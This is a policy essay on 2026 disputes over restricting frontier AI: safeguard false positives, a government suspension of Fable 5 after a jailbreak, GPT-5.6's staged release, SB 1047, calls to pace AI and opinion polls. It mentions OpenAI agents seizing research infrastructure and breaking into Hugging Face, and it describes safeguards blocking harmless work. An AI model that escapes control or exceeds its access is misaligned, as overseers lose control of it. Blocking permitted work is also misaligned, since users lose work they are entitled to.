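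An update on 7 August reduced the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People could now ask Fable about their symptoms or lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology or designing molecules still went to a weaker model. The update helped biology students a great deal, but professional drug developers still could not use Fable for their main work.

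The safeguards also hindered independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, it switched to the weaker model every time. This should worry supporters of regulation too, because mandatory testing is useful only if evaluators can reach the model they are meant to test. The government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could avoid this problem if they had access to the model without the public safeguards.

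### The directive of 12 June

Three days after releasing Fable, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

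The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it.

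Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases. It also tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, the order left attackers with almost the same capabilities as before.

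But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product. Even though weaker models could repeat Amazon's examples, the technique might still have worked on harder targets, where Fable's extra ability would matter. Officials who had not yet tested this had some reason to act before testing it, but much less reason to keep their evidence out of the letter.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users around the world got Fable back the next day. Fable had been available for three days before going offline for about 19 days.

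Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Lutnick's conditions for lifting the controls included a promise to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. The order had targeted foreigners, who regained access, but the stricter safeguard applied to everyone. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals.

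### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still off, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June about 20 companies got access.

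The stated concern was again security, especially the model's skill at finding software flaws. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI replied that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI objects to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", partly because it withholds the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

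Other critics objected to the lack of rules. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for a process that did not exist yet, so officials approved customers without published criteria or any right of appeal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at Wharton, who had described the government's use of its existing powers over AI as a "backdoor licensing regime".

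The White House cleared the model in early July, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release, according to Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, so the request may have delayed most users' access very little.

The request also did not address loss of control. Vetting customers could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face that July, because no customer was involved.

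### What the restrictions cost

It is hard to put a dollar value on the days that users lost, but suppose that the June suspension cost 100 million users $10 each, or $1 billion in total. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, the suspension would have broken even by lowering the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 3.4 million. But if other models could already do what Fable did in Amazon's report, the suspension probably had almost no effect on extinction risk. A better defence of it would rely on the risk of cyberattacks, which is what officials were worried about.

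The best figures on delay come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the European Union and 7% in Britain, relative to the United States. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

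Europeans seldom had to wait for the model ranked most capable. The study found one such delay, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, but European developers could build products on the model from the first day. Britain had no such delays.

Using public sources, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, particularly its rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the study and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. The study therefore shows that regulation can delay AI products, but gives almost no information about how much a safety law would delay them.

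Delays became rarer over time, and the researchers think one reason may be that regulators had clarified how the law applied to language models. If so, an unclear rule can restrict users' access more than an equally strict but clear one. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or Britain. Then the US government's June order cut off access to Fable for everyone, including Europeans. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

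### What the complainers want

| Complaint | Example | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | A developer blocked partway through a project | Warning of changes, and continued access to the older model |
| False positives | Harmless biology questions sent to a weaker model | More accurate safeguards, and exemptions that work |
| Secrecy | Fable's hidden limits on AI research | A notice whenever a safeguard changes an answer |
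| Arbitrary process | No published criteria for GPT-5.6 customers | Written rules, reasons and a right of appeal |
| Blocked competition | Limits on help with building rival models | The same limits for Anthropic's own researchers, or none for anyone |
| Unequal access between countries | The order against foreign nationals | Vetting by purpose instead of nationality |

Most of these complaints are about how restrictions were designed or imposed, and a government could resolve them without giving up regulation. The clearest example is Anthropic's protest against the June order. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that some investors and executives also wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions.

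Anthropic has already dealt with some of the complaints about false positives. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from cybersecurity safeguards, partly because the safeguards are more accurate and partly because Anthropic now lets Fable search for software flaws as long as it doesn't write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic also originally required that it keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, but eligible customers can now avoid this.

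Howard's complaint about competition could support a stricter rule that also covers Anthropic. If using AI to speed up frontier research is dangerous, it is at least as dangerous inside Anthropic, which has the most capable models and uses them for that purpose. Limiting only outsiders might slow Anthropic's rivals without slowing Anthropic. Amodei's later proposal for a speed limit on AI that builds better AI would apply to Anthropic too.

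Ng's objection is harder to satisfy, because a rule meant to slow frontier development has to stop somebody from developing something. Anyone who accepts the case for pacing has to accept that restriction, but can still agree with Ng that a company should not decide which of its competitors to slow down.

A few people opposed the restrictions themselves. One commenter on Cursor's forum dismissed the safeguards in Opus 4.7 as "safetyism" and recommended choosing a provider with a different attitude. Neyshabur argued that concentrating advanced abilities in a few companies slows science and harms humanity on balance. Better notices and a right of appeal would not satisfy either of them. But even these objections are to particular limits on what a model will do for its users, and are not reasons to oppose a law requiring companies to report break-ins by their agents.

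Unequal access has outlasted the June order. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, while it discussed wider access with the government. A French hospital may have the same security flaws as an American one and face the same attackers. Ng warned that other countries had seen from the June order how quickly they could lose American models, and would now invest more in alternatives such as open-source AI. If Ng is right, restricting foreigners' access could speed up the spread of models that no government can recall.

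### When may a government override a complaint?

In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle strongly supports a user who wants to risk their own money on a chatbot's advice, but it gives no support to a user who wants help making a dangerous pathogen.

Most of the people who complained in 2026 belong to neither group. The developer on Cursor's forum was endangering nobody, and Anthropic blocked the project because its safeguards could not distinguish the project from a dangerous one. Societies often accept this kind of burden. Airports, for example, search every passenger because staff can't tell in advance who is carrying a weapon. But a check like this is much easier to justify if it is quick, usually accurate and open to correction, and the safeguards in Opus 4.7 often met none of these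 conditions.

The danger of losing control of AI, by contrast, comes mainly from what developers train and how they use it internally. A patient who asks Fable about a blood test doesn't make a future superintelligence any harder to control. The patient's subscription may help pay for that superintelligence, but blocking the question doesn't change this. The harm principle therefore supports restricting the developer directly. Customers would still have to wait longer for better models, but nobody would have to treat them as suspects.

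The strongest reason for overriding users who accept the risk is that they can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Even if a billion people knowingly accepted a risk of extinction in return for better AI, about 7 billion others would face the same risk without agreeing to it. Users' objections can show that a rule has drawbacks, but they don't release the developer from its obligations to those other people.

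This argument would forbid too much if it required everyone's consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because the law limits the danger and makes careless drivers pay for the harm they cause. The lack of consent is a reason to make developers answer to a public authority, but it doesn't determine how low the risk has to be. It is also a reason to avoid careless restrictions, since a foreign engineer in California couldn't vote in elections for the government that took Fable away.

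Elections are an imperfect substitute for individual consent. A law that a legislature has debated in public has more authority over a user who disagrees with it than a private request from the White House or a hidden limit in a company's product. But no national legislature represents everyone extinction would kill, which is one reason to seek international agreement on the most dangerous systems.

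Courts in many legal systems also ask whether a milder measure would have worked equally well. Fable's hidden limits fail this test, because Anthropic could restrict the same requests openly and began to do so within days. Open limits may block a larger number of harmless requests, but the people they block know to look for help elsewhere.

The June order probably fails too, though less clearly. The government could have given Anthropic a short deadline to block Amazon's technique while leaving Fable available, and such a block was later a large part of the solution. But if officials had good evidence that a serious attack was imminent, waiting would not have been as effective. Nobody outside the government can judge whether they did, because the letter contained no evidence. Requiring the government to publish its reasons, even after a delay to protect secrets, would have helped users tell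 a sensible precaution from a mistake.

Some restrictions pass the test. Blocking nearly all biology questions was hard on biologists, but Anthropic's alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. The staged release of GPT-5.6 was short, and a brief delay for testing is among the mildest measures a government could take against a model it thinks might be dangerous. The release's main fault was the unpublished approval of individual customers, which a written standard could correct.

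### Whom the complaints represent

The more than 30 reports about Opus 4.7 are almost useless for estimating how many people had the problem, because the share of affected users who filed a report is unknown. If Claude Code had a million users and everyone affected filed a report, the safeguards would have blocked harmless work for about 30 people, or 0.003% of users. If only one affected person in a thousand filed a report, the number would be about 30,000, or 3%. Such reports are good evidence that a fault exists and can help engineers find it, but a company has to check a random sample of blocked requests to learn how common the fault is.

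The people who complain also differ from other users. Filing a report on a site for programmers takes some technical skill, and the best-known critics of Fable's hidden limits were AI researchers, who were the most likely to notice the limits and to need what was withheld. These critics could be right even though they are few, since a rule can be unfair to a small group while everyone else is content. But their anger isn't evidence that users in general oppose safety rules.

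Users' complaints don't reflect many of the harms and benefits of restricting a model. Users could not have objected to Fable's hidden limits if Anthropic had not disclosed them. If a safeguard stops an attack, the people it saves will probably never hear of it.

Some complaints have little to do with safety. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November developers protested that Claude Code was refusing commissioned work recreating existing games. The developers may have a good case, but copying a game has no obvious connection with catastrophe, so it would be a mistake to count their protests as opposition to laws against extinction risk.

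A complaint about a safeguard, even a justified one, doesn't show that the person opposes regulation. A programmer furious about losing a morning's work might still want the government to inspect frontier models. Similarly, Ng attacked Anthropic's limits on AI research but accepted those on biological weapons.

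## Developers who oppose restriction and developers who ask for it

Developers can influence whether a restriction they oppose becomes law. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, and the governor vetoed it. Two years later, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down in case that became necessary, and some chief executives called for a slower pace.

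### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the FRONTIER Act now uses. It would have required developers to publish a safety plan before training such a model and to be able to shut the model down. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

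The bill would also have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which it defined to include mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

SB 1047 dealt with internal use better than some of the 2026 bills do. Its ban applied to any use beyond training and evaluating the model, which seems to include using the model to help develop its successor. Developers would also have had to report a critical failure of technical controls if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This rule, like the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, might have required OpenAI to report its agents' takeover of its research infrastructure before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

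OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic criticised an early version of the bill, but said after Wiener amended it that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it could have applied to his own company, xAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also supported it. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng and Jeremy Howard. Howard later attacked the hidden limits in Claude Fable.

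Wiener told reporters that the bill was "light-touch" and would not impede innovation, according to Fortune (2024). Critics called its wording vague and said the bill would concentrate power in the largest companies. Ng preferred rules against specific harms, such as deepfake pornography.

Open-weight developers objected more specifically to the duty to take reasonable care that copies of their models modified by other people would not cause critical harm. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but it did not limit this duty in the same way. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so complying would have been much harder for Meta, which published its models' parameters, than for OpenAI.

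The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, did not believe this was the real reason, because a bill that also covered small models would have faced even more opposition. Newsom had earlier worried about a chilling effect on small developers.

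Whatever Newsom's motive, the objection had some merit. The bill let a state agency update the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum could change only with inflation. As training became cheaper, dangerous models could have cost too little for the law to cover. A legislature could have fixed that with an amendment, but until then the veto left the largest models without these rules too. By 2026 Newsom himself wanted the state to be able to order emergency shutdowns.

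### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the employees who signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

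The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued mainly that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

The letter's careful wording probably attracted signatures, because someone could sign without thinking that a slowdown was necessary or that AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile.

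He also reproduces a count of signatures by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The letter therefore shows that many senior researchers wanted the option of a slowdown, but not that most employees did. The other 96% may have disagreed, worked in jobs far from research, or never seen the letter before it came out.

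### Amodei's three proposals and Altman's reply

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way.
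2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei argued that spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. The essay also recommended binding regulation as the most effective way to pace development, since it would cover companies that refused to cooperate. In November, Amodei set out principles for a law, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

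Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that his reply endorsed pacing but did not accept every part of Amodei's plan. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules on independent assessments, cybersecurity and incident reporting, according to The Indian Express. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulating powerful models, but by mid-2025 he was describing AI's advances as gradual and manageable, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*. The Hugging Face breach may have changed his mind.

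### Could the companies simply stop?

David Sacks, a venture investor who advises President Trump on technology, asked why the companies need a law to stop them building superintelligence if they think it is so dangerous. The easiest way to avoid it, he wrote, "is for you to agree not to build it". He added that demanding a preferred set of regulations in return would look like blackmail.

A company that stopped alone would achieve little if its rivals were close behind. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, while everyone else continues at the same speed. The second company reaches the leader's old position after three months, so the pause delays progress at the frontier by only three months, and the former leader ends the year nine months behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's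 dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Sacks, who advises the government, was suggesting that the companies agree to stop together, which would solve this problem. But competitors who agree to limit what they make risk breaking antitrust law, so the companies could hardly do this without the government's help. Amodei had asked for permission for this reason. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations.

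Sacks still has a point about the many precautions a company can take alone. OpenAI postponed a training run in August without waiting for a law. Anthropic could likewise stop using its models to build their successors, though it would lose its lead. Amodei answers that this would leave the frontier to less careful developers or to authoritarian states, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

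Mark Zuckerberg thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful, because customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems do (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to improve safety and security, and did not ask anyone else to wait.

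Customers can punish a company only for faults they notice, and they would not normally see what a model does inside the company before its release. Liability gives companies far too little financial incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $20 trillion of damage can lose only its own $1 trillion. Lawsuits are also slow. Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement came many years after those products launched.

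Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mainly about whether the public should rely on promises that each company can drop when it falls behind. They disagree less about what a careful company should do. Meta says it has committed most of its computing power to products instead of self-improving AI, and it already uses independent evaluators. If every company did both and kept its word, much of Amodei's plan would already be in place.

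### Who would write the rules?

Other critics were more worried about Amodei's allies than about the speed of AI. In *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, Huang and Isaac quote Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, as calling the plan "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said a few companies would not solve AI safety behind closed doors. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the leading companies should not write the rules or know the people who enforce them.

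Gurley's condition is hard to meet because few people understand frontier models well enough to inspect them, and many of those people know one another. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points to METR, a nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if Accenture's staff are honest.

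The cost of complying could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $20 million audit would take 0.03% of revenue from a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, but 20% from one with $100 million. Anthropic's June proposal would exempt the smaller company unless it spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would reduce the problem, but a company just above the proposal's $500 million revenue limit would still pay 4%. Open-weight developers could face a greater burden than others of their size if a law made them responsible for copies they no longer control.

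Some of Amodei's proposals look much more like regulatory capture than others. Letting rivals coordinate is the easiest to abuse, since companies could use safety meetings to protect their profits. Amodei also backs limits on selling chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A speed limit on AI that builds better AI, however, would restrict the leading companies most, because they have the best models for that work. If it applied only at the frontier, it could even let smaller companies catch up. But a limit that slowed every company equally would keep the current leaders ahead, and Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

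### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics doubt that the companies believe their own warnings. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this charge: that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, that they distract people from present harms, and that they are meant to bring about regulatory capture. He considers all three clearly false.

His first reply is that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. That overstates what the surveys show, but the academics' concern is real and they have no shares to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio, who never worked for a major AI company, began campaigning the same year.

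Alexander's better evidence is that Amodei voiced these concerns years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so he can't have invented them to sell its shares. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a debate about strategy in October 2013, before OpenAI existed and when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser who suggested that OpenAI form a coalition of laboratories.

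He could hold his views sincerely and still choose a profitable moment to repeat them. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepared its share sale. But the essay came out four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and two months after the Hugging Face breach, and either event alone could explain the timing. Karpf's main objection is that a company in the lead should not set the pace, even if its concern is genuine.

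Alexander's last reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that says its product might kill everyone gives people a reason to ban it. When nonprofits sued in November to halt frontier development, they quoted company leaders' own warnings. This makes the warnings a risky form of advertising, though it doesn't prove that nobody has tried it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia suspects that the companies emphasise security problems because they plan to sell security products. That could explain warnings about cyberattacks, but not the ones about extinction.

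California's record weakens the charge that warnings of extinction distract lawmakers from other harms. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, he signed more than a dozen bills on known risks from AI. In his veto message he mentioned deepfakes, misinformation and online privacy among the dangers that lawmakers had addressed that year. Legislators had time for both kinds of bill, though warnings of extinction may still take up newspaper space that other harms deserve.

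Anthropic's strategy also makes its motives hard to read. Amodei believes that a careful company can induce its rivals to become more careful, and that this works better if the company is in the lead. On this theory, someone who sincerely wanted to reduce extinction risk would try to win customers, raise money and release the best models, just as someone who cared only about profit would. The two would behave differently only when safety hurt the business, for example if a speed limit took away Anthropic's lead and it had to decide whether to keep supporting the limit.

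### The opponents' interests

Opponents of restriction have money at stake too.

| Person | Position in 2026 | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Pacing and binding rules | Rules might protect Anthropic's lead |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Pacing and national rules | Rules might keep new rivals out |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | No coordinated slowdown | A slowdown might leave Meta behind |
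| Aidan Gomez (Cohere) | No rules written by the market leaders | Cohere competes with them |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | No further regulation | Developers train their models on Nvidia's chips |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (investors) | Little or no regulation | Their firm invests in AI companies |

Nvidia also agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, the leading platform for open models, for $12.9 billion. Everyone in this table has a personal interest in the question, but that alone does not refute their arguments.

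Both sides put large sums into the 2026 midterm elections. The figures below for money raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
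| Main donors | Greg Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among candidates backed for Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Supporters of stricter rules therefore spent slightly more than their main opponents. *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (UA.News) reports a separate count, based on election filings up to 20 October, of about $39 million against $34 million. Neither count is complete. Meta has its own political committee, which *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes as partly an effort to counter state regulation of AI. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

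The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting him, and he lost 39% to 35%. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. A donation also doesn't guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and had supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

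OpenAI officially supports national rules, but donations by Brockman, its president, make that support look less straightforward. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and he cancelled a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. The donations are compatible with the company's position if OpenAI wants a federal law partly to prevent stricter state ones, so a company's support for "regulation" means little until it names the law it would accept.

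Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside Anthropic as well as its rivals. That is some evidence that Anthropic was not simply paying for protection from oversight. But a large company might welcome inspection if a smaller competitor could not afford the same scrutiny.

### What motives can settle

Donation records show who paid and which candidates benefited. They can reveal that a company praises regulation in public while funding its opponents, but they can't show why anyone gave. Anthropic's $40 million is consistent with fear of a catastrophe and with wanting rules that suit the company. Andreessen's opposition to regulation may likewise come from his investments in AI, or both may come from a belief that AI will do enormous good.

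A speaker's interests affect how far to trust what he says. If Amodei would warn of disaster whether or not the danger was real, his warning is not evidence of it, and the same goes for Huang's reassurances. The danger could still be real. Anyone who wants to know whether AI might escape human control can look at the experiments on reward-seeking, or at Hugging Face's own record of the break-in, instead of relying on either man's opinion.

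Developers' motives matter more when legislators write the rules. A company can be right that AI is dangerous and still propose a threshold that excludes its own riskiest work, and few officials would know enough to notice. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by creating a nine-member board to approve changes to the thresholds. The board would have had one seat for the AI industry and one for open-source developers, but nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could have joined. A federal law could also bar evaluators with such an interest, and have the regulator choose evaluators and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers.

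## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Most respondents were worried and wanted more caution, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question.

### How many people fear extinction?

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. (Public First is a London research firm, not the political group of the same name that Anthropic funds.) In the survey, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Common Dreams quotes Politico's summary that these respondents, 63% in total, "say AI could destroy humanity one day".

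The largest of the three groups chose the mildest answer, and only 37% called the risk significant or worse. The labels also aren't tied to specific probabilities, so one person who puts the chance at 5% might call it moderate while another calls it very low.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about a danger they think is very unlikely, as many airline passengers are, so the ten-point difference from two weeks earlier doesn't mean that fear had grown by that much.

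A stricter question gives a much lower figure. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The survey was conducted for the magazine The Argument around the start of June. Someone arguing that the public fears extinction can therefore cite figures from 27% to 73%.

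None of these figures is useful evidence of how likely extinction is. Even AI researchers' estimates are weak evidence, and most poll respondents know much less about the technology. The polls are more relevant to whether a rule would be fair to the people who would bear the risk.

### Pause, slow down or stop until tested

Opinions about slowing AI down varied even more with the wording. The progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked about how fast AI is currently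 being developed (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Pause development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
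| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Support for a pause was 20 points higher in the Data for Progress poll than in Politico's. Coxon's warning can't explain the gap, because Data for Progress published its results the day after he resigned and had presumably done most of its interviews before then. If his warning had been the main influence, Politico should have found more support than Data for Progress did.

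Part of the gap comes from people who had no opinion. They made up 22% of Politico's sample but only about 7% in the poll on the Sanders–Casar plan. Among people who chose a side, 73% supported that plan and 61% supported Politico's pause, so the gap falls to 12 points.

The rest may come from the wording. Data for Progress described a pause that would end once a new regulator had set rules. It also combined the pause with a ban on superintelligence, so anyone who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. Politico's question presented the pause as the choice of people who think AI is already good enough. Someone who feared AI but hoped it would cure a disease might not have chosen that answer.

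When Quinnipiac offered both options, more respondents wanted AI companies to slow down than to stop. An advocate could accurately report that 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and an opponent that 70% did not choose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

People may support incompatible measures when pollsters don't ask them to choose. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them supported both measures.

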